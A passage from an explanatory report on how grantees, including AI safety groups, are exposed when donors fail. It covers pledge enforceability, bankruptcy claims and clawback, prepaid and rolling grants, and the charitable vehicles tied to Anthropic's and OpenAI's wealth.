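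In practice, the differences between states may matter less than they appear to. Drennan found in *Charitable Pledges* that courts almost always enforce pledges, even though about 95 per cent of charities use forms that do not tell donors they will be legally bound. Many of FTX's grantees could also have pointed to concrete steps they took in reliance on their grants. For example, ProPublica announced a team of reporters, and Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate.

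English law is stricter. A promise of a gift binds the donor only if they make it in a deed, a formal document that an individual signs in front of a witness. A grantee's reliance on the promise seldom makes it enforceable, because English courts generally treat promissory estoppel as a defence and not as a ground for suing. In *Re Hudson* (1885), a donor had promised £20,000 in five instalments to a fund for paying off chapel debts, and died after paying three. The fund's organisers had taken on liabilities in reliance on his promise but could not collect the remaining £8,000. In 1934 the Supreme Court of Canada likewise rejected Dalhousie College's claim for $5,000 that Arthur Boutilier had promised in 1920 and never paid, although his pledge form mentioned the subscriptions of others as consideration. A British grantee can avoid this problem at little expense by asking the funder to sign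 the grant agreement as a deed.

### What a binding promise pays in a bankruptcy

A grantee with a binding promise is a creditor, usually an unsecured one, meaning it has no right to any particular asset if the donor fails to pay. Lenders with security take the assets that back their loans. The estate then pays its own legal fees and other running costs, followed by certain wages and taxes. Whatever remains goes to the unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims.

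Suppose a company promises a research group $5 million in five yearly instalments, pays $1 million and goes bankrupt. A claim in bankruptcy can include debts that are not yet due, so the group can claim the remaining $4 million at once. If the estate has $20 million left for unsecured creditors with claims of $100 million, each gets 20 cents on the dollar, and the group gets $800,000. If the money takes two years to arrive, it is worth about $726,000 on the day of the bankruptcy at 5 per cent interest, or 18 cents for each dollar still owed. In those two years, the group receives none of the $2 million in instalments it expected.

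That calculation assumes that the court accepts the claim. The estate could argue that the promise never bound the company, or ask the court to cancel it as constructively fraudulent. If the group has only an even chance of winning, its claim is worth about $363,000 on average, before legal fees.

A grantee may also have to return money it received before the bankruptcy. Under section 502(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, a court must reject the claim of anyone who holds a payment that the estate is entitled to recover, until that person returns it. If the group's $1 million arrived six weeks before the filing and the estate recovers it as a preference, the group must return the $1 million before it collects anything. Its claim then rises to $5 million, so it gets about $1 million two years later and has no money from the grant in the meantime.

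Recoveries vary widely, and FTX's customers did far better than 20 cents. The plan the court approved in October 2024 entitled most of them to more than their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy filing. But payments began only in 2025, far too late for a grantee with salaries to pay in December 2022. To share in any recovery, a grantee would also have needed a valid claim against one of the bankrupt companies, and many did not know which entity had promised them money.

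Some judges have doubted that charities should compete with other creditors at all. In a 1943 case that Abely cites, a Kentucky court asked whether society benefits when a charity can collect a pledge it has not relied on, no matter how much of an insolvent estate the payment uses up. A grantee that has signed a lease because of a pledge can better answer that objection because it has a loss of its own, like the landlord and the donor's suppliers.

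Charities may also be reluctant to pursue a good claim. Duke University filed one in 2016 against the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, for the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge. It withdrew the claim within days of the first press report. A small research group that needs the money to survive may not be able to put its reputation with donors first, as a university can.

### Clauses that let a funder stop paying

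Many grant agreements do not bind the funder to pay every instalment. A funder may reserve the right to cancel for any reason on 30 or 60 days' notice, or make each payment "subject to available funds". If the donor's wealth collapses, a funder with either clause can usually stop paying without breaking the agreement, so the grantee may have no claim for later instalments. A court may decide that a funder with complete freedom to cancel never promised anything.

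Other, narrower clauses let the funder withhold a payment if the grantee misses a report, loses its charitable status, replaces the project's leader or spends money on something else. A funder needs some protection of this kind, and a well-run grantee can usually comply. But vague wording, such as a requirement for progress that the funder considers "satisfactory", gives a funder short of cash an easy excuse to delay payment.

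A grantee can ask the donor to list the grounds for cancellation, give several months' notice and cover costs the grantee cannot escape, such as a lease or notice pay. These terms help most when a donor is cutting back but still solvent. In a bankruptcy, they only increase the size of an unsecured claim. To be protected if the donor becomes insolvent, the grantee needs the money to be out of the donor's reach, for instance in escrow.

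### Conditional and unconditional promises

An unconditional promise, such as $1 million every January for five years, falls due with the passage of time alone. A conditional promise falls due only if a stated event happens. US accounting standards treat a promise to a charity as conditional if the agreement sets a real hurdle, such as a research milestone or a matching target, and frees the funder from paying if the grantee does not clear it. Routine paperwork, such as an annual report, does not count as a hurdle.

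Whether a promise is conditional has a large effect on a grantee's accounts. With an unconditional promise of $5 million over five years, the grantee records almost the whole sum as income in the first year, less a discount for the wait. Its accounts then show about $4 million of "pledges receivable" as an asset, although it has received only $1 million. If the donor fails, the grantee has to write off most of the $4 million. With a conditional promise, the grantee records income only as it meets each condition, so its accounts show less income at first but are closer to the cash it can spend. A board estimating how long the organisation would survive a donor's collapse should leave pledges out.

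Conditions also weaken a bankruptcy claim, because the estate can argue that the grantee might never have met them. Under a matching condition, a funder might promise $1 million once the grantee raises $1 million elsewhere. If the other donor fails, the grantee may lose both sums. After FTX's collapse, many AI safety groups were looking for replacement money at the same time, which would have made any matching target harder to reach.

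A grantee can also check the funder's accounts. A US private foundation must publish a tax return that shows its assets and lists the grants it has approved for future payment. A foundation with $3 million in assets and $40 million in such grants is relying on its donor's next transfer. The return can be more than a year out of date, but the grantee can ask the foundation for current figures.

### The trap in a personal pledge

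An unenforceable pledge gives a grantee little protection, so the grantee might want the donor to sign a binding one personally. But a binding personal pledge can make payment harder if the donor gives through a private foundation.

US law taxes "self-dealing", which covers most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, including its main donors. Under the Treasury regulation *Specific acts of self-dealing*, a foundation that pays an insider's legal debt has ordinarily used its assets for that person's benefit. The regulation exempts enforceable pledges to charities only if they were made on or before 16 April 1973. If a donor signs a binding pledge of $4 million today and has the foundation pay it, the donor faces a tax of 10 per cent of that sum for each year until the payment is corrected, and a much larger additional tax if it is not corrected.

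The rule creates a problem when combined with the Allegheny case. A foundation can name a centre after its donor because the regulation treats public recognition as an incidental benefit. But if the donor personally promises money for a named centre, the naming may count as consideration and make the promise binding, and the foundation can then no longer safely pay it.

Insolvency would make the trap worse. A donor might have put $50 million into a foundation years ago, personally signed the $4 million pledge and then lost everything else. The foundation would have enough money to cover the pledge, but the grantee's claim would be against the donor. Foley's *Private Foundation Grants Used to Satisfy Personal Pledges May be Self-Dealing* describes a way out, in which the grantee cancels the pledge, releasing the donor from the debt. The foundation could then choose to make its own grant, but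 the grantee would be giving up its claim in the hope of getting one. The law firm's simpler advice is for the foundation to make the pledge in the first place, with the donor signing as its trustee or officer.

Donor-advised funds have more room to pay a donor's pledge. Interim guidance from the US tax authority (the IRS), *Notice 2017-73* (2017), would let a fund's payment count towards the pledge if the charity that runs the fund does not mention the pledge when it pays, the donor gets no other significant benefit, and the donor does not claim a tax deduction for the payment. The IRS explained that these charities cannot easily tell a binding pledge from a statement of intent, because the difference depends on state law and on facts that the recipient knows better. ImpactAssets, one such charity, uses the same conditions as its own policy (*Can I make a grant from my DAF*).

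Some risk remains, because the notice deals with only one of the taxes that apply to donor-advised funds. According to Mondaq's *How Donors, Advisors and Grantees of Donor Advised Funds May Be Impacted*, the tax authority could treat payment of a binding pledge as a gift to the donor, who then gives the money to the charity. The fund could owe a separate tax of 20 per cent as a result. That argument relies on an older ruling about payments made explicitly to settle someone's pledge, so the ban on mentioning the pledge probably reduces the risk. A donor can avoid the risk by describing the pledge as an intention, but the grantee then has no claim.

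### The Anthropic co-founders' promise

The 80 per cent pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders is one of these non-binding pledges. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported it in January as a share of their wealth. Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock-market listing describes it slightly more narrowly, as 80 per cent of their personal equity in the company. The two amounts are probably close for now, since most of the co-founders' wealth seems to be in Anthropic shares.

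According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion. At the listing price of $83 a share, the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion on paper. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced the value of the pledge by about $13 billion, to $118 billion. Based on the estimates of the co-founders' wealth that Fore cites, the pledge would have been worth only about $21 billion in January.

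No grantee could sue for any of the pledged money. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Even Iowa's generous rule would not help, because Iowa's courts still require a promise, not just a statement of intent. The co-founders also have not promised the money to any particular charity.

None of this shows that the co-founders are insincere. Sataua notes that they could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, and non-binding wording keeps both options open. A company also has good reason to be cautious about describing its founders' private plans in a document that investors rely on. But a charity that hires staff expecting this money is at risk if the co-founders change their minds or the share price falls, and a lock-up restricts them from selling shares for up to a year.

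A co-founder could give a grantee a much firmer promise without making the whole pledge binding. The average co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. If a founder with that holding signed a binding promise of $10 million to a named research group, Anthropic's shares could fall by 99 per cent and the holding would still be worth $200 million, enough to pay in full unless the founder also had large debts. The founder would have to pay personally and not through a foundation. A promise of dollars would also be safer for the group than a promise of shares. If the founder promised about 120,000 shares, worth $10 million at the listing price, the same fall would leave the group with $100,000.

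## What does paying several years in advance protect, and what does it cost?

A donor can remove the risk of unpaid instalments by making a prepaid grant, which pays for several years of work at the start. The grantee then has the cash before it hires anyone. A multi-year promise may cover the same sum and work, but the donor keeps most of the money at first and pays it out as instalments fall due.

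Take a research group that costs $1 million a year to run and has a donor willing to support it for five years. If the donor goes bankrupt after 14 months, the group has spent about $1.17 million. If the donor paid $1 million each January, the group has received $2 million and can last another ten months. If the donor paid all $5 million in the first January, the group can last almost four more years.

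Prepayment would have protected FTX's grantees from losing their unpaid instalments. It would only have postponed the end of renewals, although a group with three years' money has three years to find another funder. Prepayment doesn't protect against clawback and can expose more money to it. If the Bankman-Fried brothers' foundation had paid ProPublica its whole $5 million in February 2022, ProPublica would have received the later instalments, but all $5 million could have been exposed to clawback because it would have arrived within the nine months before the bankruptcy.

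### Who holds the money after payment

Once the payment clears, the money belongs to the grantee, but the grant may limit how the grantee can use it. A general support grant can pay for anything within the charity's purposes, while a restricted grant pays for a named project. Under the rules in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee with a restricted grant from Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) must return whatever it has not spent or formally committed by the termination date, unless Coefficient agrees to an extension. A signed contract counts as a commitment even if the bill is unpaid.

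An end date can also push a grantee to spend faster than is wise. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on AI risk and similar dangers, told applicants that it could not make grants ending after 31 August that year. In a comment on the fund's call for applications, someone managing a project with several grants asked whether they would have to return leftover money, and therefore how urgently they should spend it. The fund soon lifted the limit and confirmed that active projects could keep their balances.

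The team doing the work may not legally own the grant money. Coefficient Giving pays only into an account in the legal grantee's name. A university researcher's grant usually goes to the university, and a grant to a project without its own charity goes to its fiscal sponsor. Lightcone's grants, for example, went to CFAR. A project with a fiscal sponsor should ask what would happen to its balance if the sponsor ran into debt.

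### When the bank fails

A grantee paid in advance depends on its bank instead of its donor. Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology companies and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a charity with $4 million in one account there had $3.75 million uninsured. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which took over the bank, at first offered large depositors a partial payment within a week and a certificate for the rest, whose value would have depended on what the bank's assets sold for. On Sunday 12 March the government announced that it would protect every deposit, and customers could withdraw their money on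 Monday. It did this under an emergency exception that it does not have to use again if another bank fails.

A grantee can manage this risk far more easily than the risk of a donor's collapse. It could divide $4 million among 16 banks, or use a service that spreads deposits for it. It could also buy Treasury bills, which are US government debts that mature within a year. A bill that matures just before payday pays its full value even if interest rates have risen. Longer bonds would expose the grantee to the same problem that made the bank fail, since a ten-year bond loses roughly 8 per cent of its price when rates rise by one percentage point.

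Investing the money in shares would be a worse mistake. A group with four years' funding in the stock market would lose more than a year's worth in a 30 per cent fall, which might well come at the same time as its donors' losses.

### What happened to MacKenzie Scott's grantees

The best evidence on large gifts paid up front comes from the giving of MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune derives from Amazon shares. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations, with few or no limits on how or when they could spend it. The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American non-profit that studies how donors give, followed the recipients for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau et al., 2025), draws on a survey of the leaders of 813 recipients, 43 per cent of those invited. It also compares recipients' tax filings with those of other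 non-profits with similar budgets, fields and sources of income.

The median gift was $5 million, or 77 per cent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Most recipients therefore could not have covered their costs with the gift alone for long, and they used it to supplement other income. By mid-2024, organisations that received gifts in 2020 had spent a median of only 60 per cent of the money. Nearly three-fifths of all recipients planned to spend it over two to five years, and another 36 per cent planned to take six years or more.

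Two years after the gift, the median recipient had enough accessible, unrestricted funds to cover twice as many months of expenses as the comparison group. Its spending had also grown by nearly 50 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the others. This growth offsets some of the protection, because the same cash covers fewer months of a larger payroll. In the study's first round, 73 per cent of 277 respondents said they were hiring staff or consultants for new work (Fortune, 2022).

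Critics of large one-off gifts warn of a "financial cliff", when the money runs out but the costs it paid for continue. Only 15 per cent of recipients had spent the whole gift, so most of the survey's evidence on this question is forecasts. Seven per cent expected a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs and 21 per cent expected some. Those who had received gifts in 2020 were no more worried than later recipients. Only ten of the organisations that had hired staff with the money had failed to keep posts they had meant to be permanent. Nonprofit Quarterly described recipients as more sustainable after they had spent the money, a stronger claim than the survey supports.

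Scott's advisers also chose organisations that already had stable finances, long track records and experienced leaders. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues matched the comparison group on size and type, but they could not match it on whatever had impressed those advisers. The typical recipient had 50 staff and a $7 million budget, so the results may not carry over to a new AI safety group with four employees. CEP had received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. The findings are good evidence that established charities don't usually squander a large prepaid gift, but much weaker evidence about start-ups.

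### Why foundations hesitate

CEP also surveyed 243 foundation leaders, and 52 per cent thought their own foundation should give more large, unrestricted grants lasting several years. Of those who explained why their foundation did not, 29 per cent said they were still exploring the idea or wanted to do more of it. Another 24 per cent said they lacked the resources, and the same share feared that committing future money would put the foundation at financial risk.

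Some foundations avoid long grants. The Cooper Foundation "very rarely" makes multi-year commitments. Others spread payments over several years without increasing the total. CFSEM's *Can we apply for multi-year funding?* explains that this Michigan community foundation will pay a grant over two or three years, but the amount is the same as for a one-year grant.

A foundation that fears future commitments has more reason to avoid multi-year promises than to avoid prepaying. If it promises $1 million a year for five years, it still owes $4 million after the first payment, even if its investments then halve. Had it prepaid, it would owe that grantee nothing more, though it would have less left for everyone else.

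Loss of control is a more serious concern. A funder that pays yearly can stop after a bad first year, while one that has prepaid may have to watch a failing group spend the rest. In CEP's survey, 36 per cent of foundation leaders listed recipients' inability to handle such large gifts as a drawback of Scott's approach, and one claimed to have seen many organisations "killed by the large gift". A restricted purpose and an end date give the funder some control over the money, but they don't help if the group is doing the agreed work badly. On the other hand, Exponent Philanthropy's *Using Multiyear Funding to Supercharge Your Grantmaking* points out that longer grants save both sides repeated applications and reports. That saving and the added security probably outweigh the lost control for a group with a good record, but probably not for an untested one.

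Prepayment also means fewer grants at first. With $10 million a year, a funder could start ten groups at $1 million each if it paid them annually, but only two if it prepaid five years. Adding two more each January, it would reach ten in the fifth year. That delay matters a great deal to anyone who thinks early money is the most valuable. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds linked to effective altruism, cites an argument by the writer Nan Ransohoff that the next 12 to 18 months will do most to determine whether the field can absorb the coming AI fortunes. A donor who agrees should hesitate to leave $4 million in one group's account for later years when that money could start other groups now.

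The donor also gives up investment returns by paying early. If the donor's investments earn 8 per cent a year and the grantee's Treasury bills earn 4 per cent, the donor would have to set aside about $4.31 million today to provide $1 million in each of five Januaries, starting now. The grantee would need about $4.63 million to do the same. Prepaying therefore costs about $320,000, or 7 per cent, more. If the donor had a 3 to 4 per cent chance of failing each year, missed instalments would cost the grantee about as much on average. That comparison leaves out the damage from sudden redundancies and broken leases. It also overstates the advantage of the donor's portfolio, which earns more than Treasury bills because it can lose money.

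A grantee with years of cash may also look too rich to need help. In CEP's survey of foundation leaders, 53 per cent worried that other funders would see Scott's recipients this way, but only 16 per cent said that such a gift would make them less likely to give. Half of the recipients found fundraising easier afterwards and 13 per cent found it harder. Seven per cent had heard from a funder that it was withdrawing because of the gift. Sixty-one per cent of recipients presented Scott's choice as an endorsement. An AI safety group has fewer funders to approach, and those funders know the field well, so it may gain less from the endorsement and find it harder to explain a large balance. To explain the balance, it can publish a plan that shows which year each part of the money will pay for.

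A large prepaid grant can also make it harder for a US charity to keep its status as a public charity, because the charity may have to show that enough of its income comes from the public and not from a few large donors. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts towards this test, but money from the Good Ventures Foundation, which Moskovitz and Tuna fund, does not.

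### How AI safety funders pay

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the median wait between grant approval and payment in 2024 was 22 days for American non-profits, 40 for non-profits abroad and 76 for foreign universities. The guide lists grants with several payments among the complex cases that may take longer, which suggests that a single payment is usual. A typical investigation lasts one to three months, but investigations of complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six.

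New groups tend to get short grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, said a typical first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It also set a higher bar for general support than for projects, so a new group is more likely to receive restricted money that it cannot keep as a reserve. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders of AI safety organisations offers up to $2 million for the first 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million for the next 18 to 36 months. Founders may apply for the next grant before the current one ends, even if they received the current one less than three months ago.

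The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that other bodies pay, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It says charities usually receive their money within about 20 business days of approval, though checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. The template letter for its grants to companies, *Grant Funding Award*, specifies one sum and one purpose, with no schedule of instalments and no clause about returning unspent money.

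Recipients of these grants face little risk of an unpaid instalment but a large risk of non-renewal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a full round, brings in new evaluators each time, requires every past grantee to apply again, and warns that earlier support does not guarantee more. It also offers some of its money as matching pledges, which are conditional promises. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put that year's recommendations at $34.33 million, and many applicants had chosen to take some or all of their funding as matching pledges.

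Grantees lost a source of renewals when the Long-Term Future Fund closed, although no donor had gone bankrupt. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers wanted to spend their time on other work. They are directing up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that Habryka started. The rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

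The successor typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and it started with about $1 million, enough for six grants at the top of that range. It could hardly prepay several years of anyone's salary without raising much more.

### Paying two years ahead

A funder can get much of the benefit of a long prepaid grant through rolling renewal, which means paying two years in advance and adding another year each January. The research group that costs $1 million a year would receive $2 million at the start and $1 million every January after that. It would hold two years' money just after each payment and one year's just before the next.

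The table shows how long the group could continue if its donor failed at different times.

| Donor fails after | Yearly instalments | Five years prepaid | Two years ahead, renewed yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 10 months left | 46 months left | 22 months left |
| 35 months | 1 month left | 25 months left | 13 months left |
| 59 months | 1 month left | 1 month left | 13 months left |

A five-year prepaid grant protects a group most at the start, but by the last month the group is as exposed as one paid in instalments. With rolling renewal, the group always has at least a year's money while the donor keeps paying, but the donor must advance one extra year's money at the start. At the returns assumed earlier, that $1 million earns about $40,000 a year less in the grantee's Treasury bills than it would in the donor's portfolio.

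Rolling renewal also gives the funder back some control, because it can skip the next payment if the group performs badly. The group then has a year to improve, find other support or close in an orderly way. But the funder must decide whether to pay for the third year after seeing only the first year's work. It must also review the grant every year, so both sides save less paperwork than they would with an ordinary long grant.

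When Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare programme declines to renew an eligible grant, it often pays for one more year to ease the transition, but it does not guarantee this. A bankrupt donor could not make that payment, whereas a group on rolling renewal would already have the money. The programme aims to start renewal reviews at least three months before a grant ends, so a grantee funded for two years may have only three months' money left when the review begins. If the funder began the review after the first year and paid for the third year immediately, the grantee would never have less than a year's money.

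## Does moving a donor's money into a separate entity protect grantees?

A donor who has not yet decided which groups to support cannot prepay them, but can move money into an entity that will make grants later. If the transfer is irrevocable and the donor is solvent when making it, the donor's creditors will usually have no claim on the money in a later bankruptcy. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had set money aside this way, which is one reason Open Philanthropy could keep its existing commitments when Meta's shares fell. The Future Fund seems to have had no such reserve.

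How well a separate entity protects grantees depends on who legally owns the assets, which determines whose creditors can claim them. It also depends on who can redirect or withdraw the assets, since they could leave a particular grantee unpaid, and on what the assets are, since some lose more value than others in a crash.

Suppose a founder gives a new foundation $50 million of shares in an AI company, and the foundation promises ten research groups $4 million each over four years. The shares then fall by 80 per cent and the founder goes bankrupt. The founder's creditors cannot claim the foundation's assets, but it has only $10 million left of the $40 million it promised. It could have paid every group in full by selling the shares on the day they arrived. If it had kept the shares but promised nothing, it could give the remaining $10 million to ten other groups, and the original ten would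 have no grounds for complaint.

### Four legal vehicles

The table shows who usually owns and controls the assets under US law. Whether grantees are protected also depends on which assets the donor contributes and which of them the manager keeps.

| Vehicle | Who owns the assets | Who can redirect them | Minimum yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund | The public charity that runs the fund | The charity, usually on the donor's advice | None |
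| Private foundation | The foundation | Its board, which the donor often controls | About 5 per cent of its investments |
| Irrevocable charitable trust | The trustee, for the purposes in the trust deed | The trustee, as far as the deed allows | Set by the deed, though many trusts must follow the foundation rule |
| Company-owned LLC | The LLC, which belongs to the company | The company | None |

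A donor cannot take money back from a donor-advised fund. But until the charity that runs the fund makes a grant, the donor can change their advice about where the money should go, and the charity nearly always follows it. A research group that has been told it will get $1 million from such a fund therefore has little more than the donor's promise, unless the charity itself signs a binding agreement. The money can also sit in the fund for years.

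Because the charity owns the money, the charity's own creditors can claim it. The National Heritage Foundation, a Virginia charity that ran thousands of donor-advised funds, filed for bankruptcy in 2009 after losing a lawsuit, and donors lost the balances they had meant for other charities. Large providers are much less likely to fail, but a donor moving a fortune should still check the charity's debts.

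A private foundation cannot lawfully return its money to its founder, but its board can switch its grants from AI safety to another cause, such as the arts. The required annual payout helps charities in general, but no single grantee has a right to a share of it, and it shrinks when the foundation's investments lose value. A foundation with $1 billion in shares must pay out about $50 million a year. If the shares fall by 80 per cent and stay there, the minimum soon falls to about $10 million.

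US law also puts little pressure on foundations to sell donated shares. A federal tax penalises foundations for reckless investments, but it generally does not apply to donated assets. State laws usually require a charity to diversify unless it has a special reason not to. These rules give a board with close ties to a company wide discretion to keep that company's shares.

A trust can give a grantee a firmer right because the deed can name the charity and fix the sum. A charitable lead annuity trust, for example, pays charities a set amount each year for a set number of years, then passes whatever remains to the donor's family. A research group named in the deed can generally go to court if the trustee does not pay. Some deeds let the donor or trustee replace one charity with another, so the group should check for such a clause before relying on the money.

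A trust that owes a grantee fixed payments can still fail to make them if its assets lose value. Suppose a donor puts $10 million of shares into a trust that owes a grantee $1 million a year for eight years. If the shares lose 80 per cent of their value before the first payment, the trust can make only two payments. It could make all eight if it held Treasury bills instead.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business that can own property and sign contracts separately from its owner. It can make grants, buy shares in companies or support political causes, and it doesn't have to give away a minimum amount. This flexibility has attracted wealthy donors, including Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, who set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as an LLC. But the owner can usually take the money back, and if the owner goes bankrupt, creditors can claim the owner's interest in the LLC.

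### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or distribute money directly to specific groups of people. It cites workers who lose out because of AI as one problem that may need bolder approaches. The company chose a wholly owned LLC instead of a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It also promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

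The fund received 846,840,960 shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. Anthropic has not disclosed any other assets in the fund. Over the two trading days after the first day's close, the fall in Anthropic's share price cut the fund's value by about $8 billion.

Anthropic's announcement made the contribution "subject to stockholder approval". The registration statement for the company's listing, filed eight days later, says that Anthropic had contributed the shares but does not mention a vote, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a close reading of the two documents. The contribution therefore seems to have gone ahead, but a charity negotiating a large grant from the fund could reasonably ask Anthropic to confirm that it obtained any required approval.

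Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays and to whom, at least until it approves a separate governance structure. It may donate the shares, transfer them to someone else or sell them. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has not announced a timetable for distributions and has promised more details about the fund's governance in the coming months. So far, no grantee appears to have a right to any of the money.

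The people who choose that board are unusually independent for a company of this size. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven seats. Shareholders elect the other three in a vote that the co-founders control through a special share.

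This arrangement gives grantees some reassurance about who will run the fund. The trust's shares let it elect directors but give it no claim on profits. Despite its name, it is not a charitable trust that holds the fund's money. The directors it elects must also balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, and in a crisis they might have good reasons to keep the fund's shares for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

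### How the fund could grow

The board may give the fund up to another 2 per cent of the company each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price of $83. The first three milestones are about $124.50, $187 and $280. The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Since the shares closed below $124.50 on each of their first three days, the fund could not receive its first addition before April 2027.

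Token Runner calculates that the fund's stake could grow from 5 per cent of the company to roughly 7, 9 and then 11 per cent. Each addition is at the board's discretion and would come after a long rise in the price, when the fund was already richer. The rule could greatly increase what the fund gives away in good times, but it adds nothing after a fall, so grantees cannot rely on it in a crash.

### If Anthropic failed

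If Anthropic went bankrupt, the LLC would not automatically go bankrupt too, but Anthropic's ownership of the LLC would become part of the bankruptcy estate. Whoever ran the estate could stop new grants and send the LLC's spare assets to Anthropic's creditors. That would make little difference while the fund held only Anthropic shares. Creditors are paid before shareholders, who often get nothing, so the shares would be almost worthless whoever owned them.

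Company ownership would matter much more if the fund had sold some shares. Suppose it sold $10 billion of them and bought Treasury bills. If Anthropic then failed, the LLC's $10 billion, minus the LLC's own debts, would be available to Anthropic's creditors, while an independent foundation would still have its $10 billion. Selling shares would protect the fund from a fall in their price, but protecting the proceeds from Anthropic's creditors would also require giving the money to an independent charity while Anthropic was still solvent.

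A binding grant agreement with the LLC could protect a grantee in the meantime. The grantee would be a creditor of the LLC, which must normally pay its own debts before paying anything to its owner. If the LLC had $10 billion in Treasury bills and owed grantees $1 billion, the grantees would be paid from that money before Anthropic's suppliers. They could lose this priority if a court pooled the two companies' assets and debts, though this is rare. Their claim would also be weaker if the LLC had guaranteed Anthropic's debts, or if the estate could show that the promise was constructively fraudulent.

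A charity that received shares from the fund before a collapse might have a good defence against clawback. Some American courts have held that a company's own newly issued shares are not property its creditors could have used, so giving them away takes nothing from those creditors. It is less clear whether that reasoning covers existing shares held by a subsidiary. Cash from the fund would be easier for an estate to pursue, and the exemption for gifts by individuals would not protect it.

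Anthropic does not look close to failure. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October and reported that its operations had brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The company expected to net about $117 billion more from the listing and a private share sale. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion of contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September. Paying the rest depends on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn. If it could not pay, its suppliers' claims could easily exceed anything the fund had saved.

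A smaller Anthropic gift uses a safer arrangement. In November the company pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, an independent charity, to support Bay Area non-profits through 2027. Once Anthropic pays the money in, the foundation owns it, and Anthropic's creditors could reach it only through a clawback claim. Any part not yet paid is still only a company promise.

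### The employee match

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity through a company programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by early employees and one for every share pledged by later ones. It generally limits the match to half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later employee's. An early employee with 100,000 shares could pledge 50,000, and the company would add 150,000. At $87.64 a share, charities would eventually receive about $17.5 million, three-quarters of it from Anthropic.

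Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. Those figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher match. The company recorded $541 million in matching expenses for 2025.

Many employees give through donor-advised funds, first pledging shares to the programme. Some have described their pledges as legally binding, but even a binding pledge does not move the shares. Under US tax rules, a gift of shares is normally complete when the charity or its agent receives them. If the company handles the transfer for the donor, the gift is complete when the company records the charity as the new owner. After that, the employee cannot take the shares back. The charity that runs the fund can sell them, subject to any remaining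 restrictions, and later make grants to research groups with the money.

Suppose an employee pledges 50,000 shares to a charity, then borrows heavily and goes bankrupt while still holding them. The employee's creditors can claim the shares, and the charity has at best an unsecured claim for the broken pledge. If the employee had instead given the shares to the charity while solvent, the creditors would probably get none of them.

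The lock-up has delayed that protection for many employees. They cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the shares they have pledged remain exposed to the employees' debts and to the share price. Employees who sold shares in the company's February 2026 tender offer could give cash earlier. Transformer reports that the offer let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares.

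Even after a gift is complete, a grantee does not know when it will be paid. The employee may need time to choose charities, and the donor-advised fund has no deadline for paying out. The fund's value also changes with the share price for as long as it holds the shares. In the example above, a 90 per cent fall would reduce the $17.5 million to about $1.75 million. Matching increases the number of shares a charity can receive, but the matched shares would lose as much of their value as the employee's own gift.

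### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a much better legal position than Anthropic's fund. OpenAI does not own the foundation, so if the company failed, its creditors would have no general claim on the foundation's cash or other investments.

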